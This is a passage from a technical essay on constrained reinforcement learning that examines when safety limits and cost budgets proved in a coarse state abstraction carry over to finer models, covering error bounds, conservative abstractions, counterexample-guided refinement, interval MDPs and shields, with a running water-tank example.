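In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) merge states when a chosen quantity differs between them by at most ε for every action. They study four quantities: the optimal value Q*, the model (rewards and transition probabilities), and two probability distributions over actions derived from Q*. For each, they lift the coarse model's best policy to the fine model and bound how much less return it earns there than the optimal policy.

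With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss from merging on Q* is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². No policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is empty once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2. At γ = 0.99 that is 0.005, on a quantity that ranges up to 100. Merging on the model gives a much larger bound,

2ε · (1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where |S| is the number of fine states. With a thousand states and γ = 0.99, it is empty unless ε is below about 5 in 100 million. The number of states enters because small errors in individual transition probabilities can add up.

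These results concern only reward, and the bound for Q* cannot extend to a separate cost. The ward and the store room have the same Q*, so ε is 0 for them, but the coarse model let the robot use twice its budget. No formula that depends on ε alone can bound that overrun, so the criterion for merging states has to include their costs.

### What a small error does to a budget

Suppose, then, that the designer has compared them. Let e_c be the largest difference, over all fine states and actions, between the true cost c(s, a) and the coarse model's cost c̄(φ(s), a). Let e_P be the largest error in the coarse transition probabilities in the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences:

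Σ |P(fibre of x′ | s, a) − T̄(x′ | φ(s), a)| ≤ e_P for every s and a,

with the sum running over the coarse states x′. Each step's cost lies between 0 and C. If any two members of a fibre differ by at most e_c and e_P in this sense, the coarse model meets both conditions whatever weights the designer chose, because an average of the members lies within the same distance of each of them.

Take any coarse policy. Write V̄(x) for its expected discounted cost from x in the coarse model, and V(s) for the expected discounted cost of the lifted policy from s in the fine model. If the policy takes action a in s, the gap between the two figures splits into three parts:

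V(s) − V̄(φ(s)) = [c(s, a) − c̄(φ(s), a)]
+ γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [V(s′) − V̄(φ(s′))]
+ γ Σ [P(fibre of x′ | s, a) − T̄(x′ | φ(s), a)] · V̄(x′).

Let D be the largest size of this gap over all states. The first part is at most e_c, and the second is at most γD. In the third, the differences in square brackets add up to zero, so we can subtract a constant from V̄ without changing the sum. V̄ lies between 0 and C/(1 − γ). Subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers no larger than C/(2(1 − γ)), so the third part is at most γ·e_P·C/(2(1 − γ)). Hence D ≤ e_c + γD + γ·e_P·C/(2(1 − γ)), and solving for D gives

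D ≤ e_c/(1 − γ) + γ·e_P·C/(2(1 − γ)²).

If the policy randomises, averaging over its actions gives the same result.

With γ = 0.99, e_P = 0.001, e_c = 0 and C = 1, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001/(2 × 0.0001) = 4.95, so a policy's cost in the fine model may be up to 4.95 higher than the coarse model predicts. To guarantee that the cost stays within a budget of 10 in the fine model, the planner has to use a budget of 5.05 in the coarse one. The budget shrinks by almost half even though an L1 error of 0.001 misplaces only 0.0005 of the probability, or one step in 2,000.

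The bound is pessimistic because a small error in the coarse model's transition probabilities can cause a much larger error in expected cost. Suppose that in the coarse model a policy keeps the agent in a cost-free state forever, but in fact the agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance at each step of falling into a state that costs 1 per step from then on. The coarse model gives an expected cost of 0, while the true expected cost is 4.72.

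The error grows with the square of the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), while the largest possible total cost grows only linearly with the horizon. In the table, e_P = 0.001, e_c = 0 and C = 1 throughout.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible total cost | Bound on the shift | Shift as a share of the largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.45% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.95 | 4.95% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 499.5 | 49.95% |

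An agent that plans further ahead needs a more accurate coarse model to keep the same limit, even if nothing else about the task changes.

The bound also holds for policies that use details the coarse model lacks. In the exact case, we built a coarse counterpart for each fine policy π from the predictions of an observer who sees only the coarse history. When the match is approximate, the observer's probability for the next coarse state is an average of the true probabilities over the fine states the agent may be in. Each of those is within e_P of the coarse model's probability, so their average is too. The same argument applies to costs, with e_c in place of e_P. Running the recursion over coarse histories instead of states gives the same bound on the difference between the true cost of π and the coarse cost of its counterpart. The bound therefore also limits how much an agent with a finer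 model can gain by exploiting errors in the coarse one.

### Long runs and zero tolerance

Many limits cap the probability of an accident over a fixed number of steps. For these, the natural measure of error is the total variation distance, which Ferns and colleagues define as half the L1 distance. Call its largest value e. Imagine that the coarse and fine models run side by side, with their random draws arranged to agree as often as possible. As long as they have agreed so far, they agree on the next step with probability at least 1 − e. They therefore agree for N steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᴺ, and the probability of any event in those N steps differs between the models by at most

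1 − (1 − e)ᴺ.

For e = 0.001 and N = 1,000 this is about 0.63. A policy with zero accident probability in the coarse model may therefore have an accident in about 63 of 100 runs, and it does if the coarse model omits a hazard that strikes with probability 0.001 at every step. To guarantee a true accident probability of at most 0.05 over 1,000 steps, e would have to be about 0.00005 or less, even if the coarse model's probability is zero.

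A limit of exactly zero is the least robust to model error. It can't be tightened to leave a safety margin, because that would require a negative probability. A tiny change in the model can also greatly reduce the reward available under it. Suppose the limit allows no overflow, and in the agent's model sound valves never overflow. The agent can clean the valve and fill whenever it is sound, for an average reward of 0.9. If a new estimate puts the chance of overflow through a sound valve at one in a million, the same limit rules out filling, and the reward drops to whatever the agent gets for leaving the tank alone. With a limit of 0.05, the same revision would have made almost no difference.

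Whether a system meets a limit of zero depends on which transitions are possible. A coarse model can have every positive probability wrong and still give the right answer, provided it includes every transition the real system can make. Conservative models, including interval models that give a range for each probability, rely on this.

### Slack

Whether a small change in the model makes the problem unsolvable depends on how much room the limit leaves. Suppose the operator requires the agent to fill the tank on every run, with an overflow probability of at most 0.04. Cleaning and then filling meets this limit exactly, and no policy does better. If new data raise the estimated share of valves that stick after cleaning from 10% to 10.1%, the lowest achievable overflow probability becomes 0.0404, and no policy meets the limit. With a limit of 0.05, cleaning and then filling would still be acceptable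 if the share rose to 12.5%.

The Slater condition, which comes from convex optimisation, rules out this kind of collapse. For a constrained MDP, it requires some policy whose cost is strictly below every budget, J_c(π) < d. Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the usual reference for the theory. If costs can't be negative, a budget of zero never satisfies the condition, because J_c(π) can't be below zero.

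Slack also limits what a safety margin costs. Let π* be the best policy within the budget d, and let π₀ be a policy whose cost is at most d − ζ. Suppose the planner needs a margin Δ no larger than ζ. An agent that picks π₀ with probability Δ/ζ at the start of each run, and π* otherwise, has an expected cost of at most d − Δ. It gives up a return of

(Δ/ζ) · (J(π*) − J(π₀)),

and the best policy within the tighter budget gives up no more than that. In the tank, π* earns 1.25 at a cost of 0.05, and cleaning the valve and filling only when it is sound earns 0.9 at no cost, so ζ = 0.05. A margin of 0.01 can then cost at most 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07. The actual loss is 0.05, since the best policy within a limit of 0.04 earns 1.2. As ζ shrinks towards Δ, the guaranteed return shrinks to that of π₀, and below Δ the argument gives nothing.

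Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, prove a bound of this kind for an added limit. Their agent moves through a continuous space and must stay in a safe region for N steps with probability at least α. The planner divides the space into cells, treats every point in a cell like one representative point, and solves a constrained MDP on the cells. In the real system, the resulting policy stays safe with probability at least

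α − N · h · M · μ · Δₓ.

Here Δₓ is the diameter of the widest cell, M is the number of cells, μ is the volume of the largest cell, and h bounds how fast the probability density of the next position changes with the current position. On a regular grid, M·μ is roughly the volume of the safe region.

To guarantee α, the planner aims for α plus the error term. The error term must therefore be smaller than 1 − α, and the grid model must contain a policy that meets the higher target. This is the slack requirement again, so no grid is fine enough for α = 1. For lower values of α, the error shrinks in proportion to Δₓ as the grid gets finer, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension of the space.

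The guarantee can also be useless where the method works well. In one test by Schmid and colleagues, a vehicle moves for 15 steps in a 10 × 10 square, with cells 0.2 wide and Gaussian noise of variance 0.025 on its position. The noise alone makes h at least 24. If the safe region fills most of the square, the error term is several thousand, and any value above 1 makes the guarantee useless. The term is so large because it is calculated as if the density changed at its steepest possible rate at every point of the region. Schmid and colleagues measure their policies' safety by simulating 1,000 runs.

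Their experiments also show why planners can't count on an optimising agent to leave a margin on its own. They required a probability of 0.6 of reaching a target safely, and first used the standard objective, which minimises the average cost of all runs, including failed ones. In the simplest environment, failed runs cost 0.96 on average and successful ones 16.38, mostly because in many failed runs the vehicle just stayed near its starting point. The controller was using its permitted 40% of failures to lower the average cost. (Their remedy is to count only the cost of safe runs.) A policy like this sits right at the limit in the coarse model, so any unfavourable error in that model makes it violate the limit.

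### Errors everywhere and errors on average

The bounds so far use the largest error over all states and actions, which is why they hold for every policy. Learning algorithms measure something weaker, the average error over the data they have collected. The same recursion shows what an average is worth. Unrolled along a run, it adds up the local errors at the states the agent visits, so the shift in a policy's expected cost is at most

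1/(1 − γ) × the average of [ e_c(s, a) + γ·C·e_P(s, a)/(2(1 − γ)) ],

where e_c(s, a) and e_P(s, a) are the errors for one state and action, and the average weights each pair by how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted. If the policy visits the same pairs as the data, in about the same proportions, a small average error in the data gives a small shift. If it visits any pair at most k times as often as the data do, its average error is at most k times theirs.

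The tank example shows how the two measures differ. The coarse model predicts an overflow probability of 0.04 for every filling. The true probability is 0 for a sound valve and 0.4 for a sticking one, so the errors are 0.04 and 0.36, and the uniform error is the larger of these, 0.36. To guarantee a limit of 0.05, the planner would have to aim for a predicted probability of 0.05 − 0.36 = −0.31, which is impossible, so the uniform bound gives no usable limit for an agent that always fills. This result is correct, because an agent that filled only through sticking valves would overflow the tank on 40% of its fillings.

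Suppose the data come from an agent that always cleans the valve. The average error is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.072, but the errors cancel in the overall overflow rate, so the predicted rate is exactly right for any policy with the same mix of valves among its fillings. If the agent skips the cleaning, sticking valves become five times as common as in the data. The average error could then be as high as 5 × 0.072 = 0.36, though it is actually 0.2. The mix can also change when valves stick no more often than in the data. If the agent always cleans but fills only when the valve sticks, sticking valves make up all of its fillings instead of a tenth, and k is 10.

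If the data contained no sticking valves, the average error could be zero and k would be infinite. More data of the same kind would not help, because it would make the designer surer of the average error but would still include no sticking valves.

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives a general version of this conversion. On a finite set of states, the worst error is at most the average error divided by the probability of the rarest state in the data. For the half-full tank, this bound is 0.072/0.1 = 0.72, which is twice the true worst case. If the data cover |S| states evenly, the worst error is at most |S| times the average. Rosas also points out that the average error does not bound the worst error without some condition on coverage.

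Some methods compare states under one policy only, which narrows the guarantee further. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) study distances of this type in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, because the original metric looks at the worst action and so merges states cautiously. An earlier policy-specific distance averaged the rewards over the policy's actions before comparing them, so two states with quite different actions and rewards could be at distance zero. Their version compares the rewards of individual actions, and they prove that the values of two states under the policy differ by no more than the distance between them. This is a problem for a limit because the guarantee covers only that policy. If the agent's current policy always leaves the tank alone, a sound valve and a sticking one are at distance zero under either version, since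 nothing the agent does tells them apart. The distance changes once the agent starts filling the tank, but by then the abstraction may already have merged the two states. Training also minimises the squared error on samples from past experience, so in practice the guarantee for the exact distance becomes one about averages. Whether learned representations can support an error margin for a limit is a separate question.

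### Guarantees that stop at the reward

The result of Schmid and colleagues covers an added limit. Two other recent guarantees cover only reward, although one uses constrained MDPs and the other refines abstractions according to their error.

Cipollone and colleagues ask whether the fine system can reproduce what the coarse model specifies. For each coarse state and action, the coarse model specifies the return the agent collects before it leaves the fibre, and the discounted probability of leaving for each other coarse state. The abstraction is (α, β)-realizable if, for every coarse state and action, some partial policy falls short of the return by at most α, after the shortfall is multiplied by 1 − γ, and short of each discounted exit probability by at most β. The partial policy must do this from every fine state through which the agent can enter the fibre.

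The entrance matters because later exits are discounted more. In one grid world with γ = 0.95, one entrance is 11 steps from the exit and another is 21, so the discounted exit values are 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57 and 0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34. If the coarse model specifies 0.6 and the tolerance is β = 0.09, the near entrance is within tolerance but the far one is not. No partial policy can fix this, so the designer must either specify a lower value or divide the region differently.

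When the abstraction is realizable, a coarse policy has a fine counterpart, which strings the partial policies together and whose return falls short of the coarse figure by at most

α/(1 − γ)² + β·|S̄| / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄)).

|S̄| is the number of coarse states, and γ̄ is the coarse model's discount factor, which may be lower than γ because a coarse step can cover many fine ones. The number of fine states doesn't appear, so the bound applies to continuous environments too. It still demands great accuracy. With γ = 0.99, γ̄ = 0.9 and ten coarse states, β = 0.001 gives a bound of 1,000 when the largest possible return is 100.

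The method finds each partial policy by solving a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises its reward inside the fibre subject to a minimum on how often it reaches each neighbouring coarse state. These constraints set navigation targets and do not limit any other cost. In the hospital, turning left and turning right each perfectly realize the coarse action that takes the robot from the depot to "corridor", with α = β = 0. The conditions do not favour the store room over the ward, where the cost is 1.

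The conditions also limit only how far the fine system may fall short of the coarse figures. Exceeding those figures is welcome for a reward but not for a cost. An agent that reaches a high-cost region sooner or more often than the coarse model specifies satisfies the exit conditions and can still break a budget. To preserve a limit, the abstraction would need a ceiling on the cost inside each fibre and both a floor and a ceiling on each exit figure. The bound on the shift above could then apply. The paper's learning algorithm corrects the coarse model during learning by lowering a coarse reward when the partial policy it has learned earns less, but it has no matching step for costs.

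A milder version of realizability requires the partial policy to succeed only on average over a distribution of entrances. Cipollone and colleagues introduce it because a learner can't check every entrance from samples. The same bound on return holds if the distribution is the one the finished policy produces.

Rosas bounds the error in the estimated optimal value by

1/(1 − γ) × (learning error + abstraction error).

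The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving its coarse problem, and the abstraction error is a bisimulation-style distance between each state and the states that represent it. The formula leads to a refinement rule in which the agent plans with a coarse model until the learning error falls to the level of the abstraction error, then switches to a finer one. In three small test environments, agents following this rule reached the optimal return with abstractions whose effective size was between 13% and 32% of the full set of state-action pairs. Exact bisimulation merged nothing in any of these environments. The experiments use the average distance over all pairs, while the theorem uses the worst-case distance.

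The savings come from tolerating errors in value that don't affect the optimal policy, which helps little once a binding budget rules out that policy. A designer could include costs in the distance alongside rewards, which would keep the states apart if their costs differed. But the theorem would still bound only the error in one optimal value, and the cost of the policy the agent runs would need the separate calculation above.

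Rosas's scheme also raises a problem that no error bound addresses. Its abstractions are soft, meaning that a fine state belongs to several coarse states with different probabilities, and the paper notes that successive abstractions need not be nested. The old coarse state therefore can't always be determined from the new one, so a cost budget defined on the old states doesn't automatically carry over to the new ones, and the designer has to restate it each time the resolution goes up.

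## When does a safety proof in a coarse model hold in every finer one?

An error margin guarantees a safety limit only if the designer knows how large the coarse model's error can be. Model checking, which proves properties of systems by exhaustive computation on a model, often uses a conservative abstraction instead. This is a coarse model that may overstate the probability of failure but never understates it, so any limit on that probability that holds in the coarse model also holds in the original system.

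### Keeping every member's behaviour

An averaged coarse model has one set of transition probabilities for each coarse state and action, while a conservative one keeps a separate set for each fine state in the fibre. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* uses a conservative model in which a coarse state x has one option for each fine state s in its fibre and each action a available in s. This option leads to x′ with probability P(fibre of x′ | s, a). At each step any option can be taken, as if an adversary chose which fine state in the fibre the system was in.

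In the tank, the option for a sticking valve gives "half full" a failure probability of 0.4, ten times the averaged figure, so an agent that always fills breaks the 0.05 limit. To stay within it, the agent can fill on at most one run in eight, since 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.05. If it also cleaned the valve every time, it would overflow on one run in 200 and earn 0.15 per run, compared with 1.2 if it always filled. The bound is cautious, but it doesn't depend on how often valves stick, so it still holds if the agent skips the cleaning.

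To prove the bound in general, let F_k(s) be the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching a failure state within k steps from the fine state s. Let U_k(x) be the same figure for the coarse state x, with the maximum taken over all options. A coarse state counts as a failure if any of its members does. The claim is that F_k(s) ≤ U_k(φ(s)) for every s and k. For k = 0 both figures are 0 or 1, and the left one is 1 only if the right one is. Now suppose the claim holds for k. If φ(s) is a failure state, then U_{k+1}(φ(s)) = 1 and the claim holds for k + 1 as well. Otherwise

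F_{k+1}(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · F_k(s′)
≤ maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U_k(φ(s′))
= maxₐ Σ P(fibre of x′ | s, a) · U_k(x′)
≤ U_{k+1}(φ(s)).

The first inequality is the claim for k. The last holds because every action in s is among the options of φ(s), and U_{k+1} is the maximum over those options. Letting k grow extends the result to runs of any length.

So if the conservative model never fails, or fails with probability at most p, the same is true of the original system. F_k covers every policy, including policies that use memory or details the coarse model lacks, so an agent can't get round the bound by learning those details. If a designer forbids some actions in some coarse states, the same proof works with the maximum over the permitted actions, and it bounds every fine policy that keeps to the permitted list. It also works for a budget on expected discounted cost, if each option carries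 the cost c(s, a) of its member. (Limits that compare several runs need separate treatment.)

Splitting coarse states can only tighten such a bound. Suppose ψ refines φ, and the designer builds a conservative model for each from the same fine system. Every option of a ψ-state y comes from some fine state in y. That fine state also belongs to the larger φ-state g(y), which therefore has the same option, with the probabilities added up over larger groups. We can now repeat the proof with the ψ-model in the role of the fine system, which gives

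true probability ≤ bound from ψ ≤ bound from φ.

The variant with rusty valves (overflow probability 0.2) and gritty valves (0.6) is a numerical example of this. Suppose the agent always cleans, which leaves 90% of valves sound, 5% rusty and 5% gritty, and then always fills.

| States that the model distinguishes | Lowest overflow probability it allows | Highest overflow probability it allows |
|---|---|---|
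| Half full | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sound, sticking | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Sound, rusty, gritty | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The designer can prove that the agent respects the 0.05 limit only with the last model, although the agent behaves the same way in all three. With the middle model, the designer could still let the agent fill through every sound valve and through five out of six sticking valves.

The general form of this relationship is simulation, a one-way version of bisimulation. One state simulates another if the two have the same labels (such as "overflow") and the first can match every choice of the second. A choice matches another if its next states simulate the other's next states with matching probabilities. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* proves that any safety statement true of a state is also true of every state it simulates.

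These safety statements can be nested. One example is "with probability at most 0.15, the agent reaches a state from which it could cause an overflow with probability above 0.3". This is true of an agent that always cleans in the original tank, where every sticking valve overflows with probability 0.4, because only the sticking valve qualifies and the agent meets one on 10% of runs. In the coarse model "half full" also qualifies, and the agent reaches it on every run, so the check fails. The coarse model overstates what the agent could do from each state, which enlarges the set of dangerous states and raises the probability of reaching one. Both errors make the check more cautious.

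### Why "the agent can" does not carry down

Suppose the operator also requires the agent to be able to fill the tank without overflow on at least 98% of runs. In the conservative model, it can do so on every run by taking the sound-valve option each time. In reality, the best policy is to clean the valve and always fill, which succeeds on 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 96% of runs. The requirement can therefore be met in the conservative model but not in reality.

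The coarse model's extra options can only raise the highest probability of reaching a given set of states. That probability is therefore an upper bound for the finer model, which is what the operator needs for an overflow. Finishing a task or returning to a safe state requires a lower bound, which the coarse maximum may not provide. For example, Piribauer and Zschuppe's counter can reach zero in the coarse model but not in the finer one.

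A guarantee about whatever the agent does carries down to every finer model, but a claim about what the agent can do does not necessarily, whether the event is good or bad. For example, "Whatever permitted actions the agent takes, it finishes within ten steps with probability at least 0.9" carries down because it is equivalent to an upper limit of 0.1 on the probability of not finishing in that time.

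To prove that the agent can do something, the designer needs a second, pessimistic kind of transition. The agent picks the action, and the opponent then picks the member for which that action works worst. If L_k(x) is the probability of reaching the goal within k steps that the agent can guarantee from x, then outside the goal

L_{k+1}(x) = maxₐ minₛ Σ P(fibre of x′ | s, a) · L_k(x′),

where the minimum runs over the members s of x, and a must be available in all of them. A coarse state belongs to the goal only if all its members do. Reversing the inequalities in the earlier proof shows that the coarse policy that attains L, once lifted, reaches the goal with at least that probability from every member. In the tank, filling from "half full" has a guaranteed success rate of 0.6, so the 98% requirement stays unproved. Splitting "half full" into sound and sticking raises the guaranteed rate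 to 0.96 for an agent that cleans, and lowers the optimistic rate from 1 to 0.96.

For systems without probabilities, model checkers distinguish "may" transitions, which at least one member of a coarse state can make, from "must" transitions, which every member can make. Proofs that something never happens use the may transitions, and proofs that the agent can make something happen use only the must transitions.

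Keeping the agent's choice of action separate from the opponent's choice of member turns the coarse model into a two-player game. *A Lazy Abstraction Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (Szekeres, Marussy and Majzik, 2024) distinguishes methods that use such stochastic games from methods that use MDPs. An MDP whose options combine the two choices gives only the extremes over everything that could happen. Solving the game once with the opponent hindering the agent and once with the opponent helping gives both a lower and an upper bound on what the agent can achieve. A wide gap between the bounds shows that the coarse model is too crude.

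### Finding the state to split

A failed check in a conservative model may reveal a real danger, or it may come from merging states that behave differently. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000 for systems without probabilities, distinguishes the two cases and uses the false alarms to decide which merged states to split. The 2008 framework extends this method to MDPs.

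We can apply the loop to the tank with rusty and gritty valves. The agent always cleans and then fills, and the designer starts with the single state "half full".

1. Check the limit. The highest overflow probability is 0.6, so the check fails.
2. Extract a counterexample, a small part of the coarse model that is enough to break the limit. Here it consists of the move to "half full" with probability 1, followed by an overflow with probability 0.6.
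3. Test whether the real system can reproduce it. The algorithm pairs each coarse state in the counterexample with all its members and strikes out those that can't make the required step. Only gritty valves overflow with probability 0.6, so it strikes out the sound and rusty ones. Cleaning would then have to lead to a gritty valve every time, but it does so on only 5% of runs. The counterexample is spurious.
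4. Split "half full" into the members that could reproduce the overflow and the members that couldn't, which separates gritty valves from the rest. Then check again.

The second check still fails because the merged sound and rusty valves have an overflow probability of up to 0.2, which gives a bound of 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.22. The same test shows that this counterexample is also spurious, because only 5% of runs produce a rusty valve. A second split lowers the bound to 0.04, which is within the limit. A designer who knew about valves might have separated sound valves from sticking ones first, which would have given a bound of 0.06.

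If the agent can also skip the cleaning, the maximum overflow probability in the last model is 0.2. The real tank can reproduce every step of that counterexample, so splitting states further won't help. The designer has to forbid skipping or limit how often the agent fills the tank after a skip.

As in the tank, one split need not remove a spurious counterexample. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* gives an example in which a spurious path to failure survives a split and runs through one of the two new states. A good split does remove at least one way of matching the counterexample to the finer model. In a finite system the refinement loop ends because there are only finitely many ways to split the states.

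A single failing run is a counterexample to "the system never fails", but a counterexample to a limit on a probability must include enough runs for their total probability to exceed the limit. If a system fails with probability 0.01 in each round, it takes 299 separate runs to show that it fails with probability above 0.95, but a single loop containing the failing transition shows the same thing. The 2008 framework therefore uses small MDPs, which can contain loops, as counterexamples. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. A simple procedure finds a minimal one, from which no more transitions can be removed. It deletes transitions one at a time and keeps each deletion if the remaining model still breaks the limit.

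Szekeres and colleagues refine during exploration, so they split only the states that the search reaches. They found that a direct extension of the non-probabilistic method would overestimate the failure probability with no control over the size of the error. They therefore require all states under one label to offer exactly the same actions, which brings their method close to bisimulation.

### Intervals, and a gap that refinement doesn't close

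A continuous system has infinitely many fine states, so a designer can't list an option for each. An interval MDP instead stores a range for each transition probability. When the half-full tank is filled, it overflows with probability between 0 and 0.4 and ends in a safe state with probability between 0.6 and 1. The opponent may choose any values in those ranges that add up to 1.

Ranges don't record which probabilities occur together. Suppose a coarse state has two members. One moves to A or B with probability ½ each, and the other does the same with C and D. A and C are failure states, so each member fails with probability ½. But the range for each of the four next states runs from 0 to ½, so the opponent can give ½ each to A and C, which makes the bound on the failure probability 1. If the designer had merged A and C into one failure state, its range would have contained only ½.

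Splitting "failure" raised the bound from ½ to 1. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumed that each coarse state keeps its members' options unchanged. Both interval bounds are valid, so a designer can keep the smaller one. But an agent that uses only its newest interval model might be unable to reproduce a safety proof it had from a coarser model.

Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) prove in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* that one common way of building the ranges can leave a gap between the lower and upper bounds, however fine the partition. In their setting, the next state depends on the current state, the action and a random disturbance. The designer divides the space into regions and the possible disturbances into cells, then works out where each region can land under each cell. A cell's probability counts towards the lower end of the range for a target region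 only if the whole starting region must land in that target under the cell, and towards the upper end if any part of it can.

Now suppose the dynamics stretch regions, so that a starting region always lands across more than one target. Every lower end is then 0, and every cell counts towards at least two upper ends. If cells with a total probability of ½ carry the whole starting region into the goal, the upper ends for the regions inside the goal add up to at least 1. The ranges therefore allow the system to reach the goal always or never, so the bounds on the probability of reaching it are 0 and 1. A finer grid shrinks the starting region and the targets together, so each starting region still lands across more than one target.

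Gracia and Lahijanian analyse a remedy called a set-valued MDP. For each disturbance cell, it stores the cell's probability and the set of regions in which the system may land. The opponent can choose only how to divide that probability within the set. In the example, half of the probability can land only in regions inside the goal, so the lower bound is at least ½. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for tasks with a fixed time horizon, the bounds from a set-valued MDP converge to the best achievable probability as the grid gets finer. The proof assumes that the designer knows the dynamics, that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous (nearby states and disturbances lead to nearby next states), and that the density of the next state is bounded.

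They tested both kinds of model on a temperature controller that had 20 steps to bring the temperature between 20.75 and 21.25 without leaving the range from 19 to 22. After eight rounds of refinement, with 1,280 states and 256 disturbance cells, the set-valued model's bounds were within 2% of each other, but refinement did not improve the interval model's bounds. For a simulated cart that had to reach a charging station past obstacles, the interval model's lower and upper bounds were practically 0 and 1 over a large part of the space.

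Gracia and Lahijanian prove the negative theorem for a particular construction on a uniform grid, not for interval MDPs in general. They note that earlier methods, which compute the tightest possible ranges under restrictions such as linear dynamics or additive Gaussian noise, do converge. Even when the gap does not shrink to zero, the interval model's safety proofs remain valid. However, the designer cannot prove some true claims, and may have to forbid a safe policy no matter how fine the grid is.

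### Shields and learned controllers

A shield is a program that sits between a controller and its environment and replaces actions that would break a limit. One way to build it uses an invariant, a set G of safe coarse states that the system never leaves while it keeps to permitted actions. Unlike in the exact case, the members of a fibre don't have to behave alike. The designer permits an action in a coarse state only if it is certain to keep the system in G from every member of that state's fibre, and the shield blocks all other actions. Each state in G must have at least one permitted action.

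The controller can refine its model without changing the shield, as long as each new state still determines the old coarse one. For the tank, a shield against all overflows would block filling from "half full". If the shield were recomputed after the split, it would allow filling through sound valves.

Many practical shields offer weaker assurances. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) shield a traffic-light controller in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*. The state records the number of cars waiting on each of the four roads into a junction and the controller's current command. Queues can grow without limit, so the coarse model caps each count and merges longer queues into the state at the cap. During operation, a monitor updates the estimated probabilities and records visits to merged states. At regular intervals, the system builds a new coarse model, refines it if necessary, and computes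 a new shield.

The shield minimises a long-run average that combines traffic performance with a penalty for each override of the controller, so it sets no hard limit on any event. The coarse model isn't conservative either, because a merged state has the transition probabilities of a queue exactly at the cap, and much longer queues may behave differently.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) uses a conservative model to check a trained neural network controller. The controller's actions sometimes misfire with known probabilities, for example by failing to execute or by executing twice. The physics is otherwise deterministic and known. The method covers the possible starting positions with boxes, divides each box according to the action the network chooses, and uses interval arithmetic to find a box that contains every position the system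 could reach next. It counts a box as a failure if any point in the box is a failure.

The network already fixes the agent's action, so the only choices left in the coarse MDP come from the abstraction. The highest probability of failure within k steps in the coarse MDP is an upper bound on the true probability for every starting point in the box. The designer can then identify a region of starting points from which the failure probability is certain to stay below a chosen threshold. Bacci and Parker applied the method to two standard control problems, a pole on a cart and a pendulum.

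*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) applies these tools while the agent is still learning. The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and discovers unsafe states by entering them. The algorithm divides the explored space into boxes so that every unsafe state the agent has visited lies in a box marked unsafe. These boxes may also contain safe states, up to a set rate. The algorithm estimates a coarse MDP from the observed transitions.

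When the agent breaks its safety requirement too often, a model checker extracts several small counterexamples from this MDP. Each becomes a simulator in which the agent practises offline and receives a penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe state. The agent then returns to the real environment, and the algorithm updates the boxes with what the agent finds there.

Ji and Filieri tested the method on problems from the literature and from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments. In these preliminary experiments, it reduced safety violations during exploration by an average of 40.3% compared with Q-learning and DQN, two standard learning algorithms, and by 29.1% compared with earlier safe-learning methods, with comparable rewards. The method can't prevent the first visit to a hazard, because it treats every state as safe until the agent finds otherwise.

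### Behaviour that the coarse model leaves out

A safety proof in a coarse model holds in every finer one only if the coarse model already allows every behaviour possible in the finer one. The induction uses this premise in its last inequality, where the behaviour of the fine state s must be among the options of φ(s).

Suppose some of the tank's valves are cracked, and filling through one overflows the tank with probability 0.7. If the designer listed options only for sound and sticking valves, 0.4 is no longer an upper bound for "half full". The check gives the same result as before, so the designer cannot detect the omission from it.

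Ranges estimated from data can leave out behaviour even when the data are plentiful. Suppose 10,000 fillings after cleaning produced 400 overflows. A 95% confidence interval for the overflow probability runs from about 0.036 to 0.044. This interval is a good estimate for the mix of valves in the data, but it contains neither the 0 of a sound valve nor the 0.4 of a sticking one. An interval MDP built from it has the same fault as the averaged model. A conservative range would have to cover the overflow probability of each kind of valve, including kinds absent from the data.

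New actions, such as the bypass pipe, cause the same problem for a conservative model, but a shield with a list of permitted actions blocks them by default. A designer can treat unfamiliar states similarly by giving every untested state and action an option that leads straight to failure. The bound then holds whatever the finer model contains, but the agent can't use a discovery until someone has tested it.

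## Which limits change simply because states are divided more finely?

A conservative model can preserve a bound on a cost or an accident probability because pullback gives each finer state the cost or label of the coarser state that contains it. Other limits depend on the list of states itself, such as caps on the number of states an agent may make unreachable, on the entropy of its next state, or on an average that counts every state equally. The capped quantities can change when the agent divides its states more finely, even if the old abstraction was exact and the agent behaves as before.

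### An average over all states

Penalties for side effects show the problem. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a penalty meant to keep an agent from doing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the shortest path to its goal, without the designer having to list every kind of damage. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β · d(s; s′), where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state (for instance, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing), and β sets the strength of the penalty.

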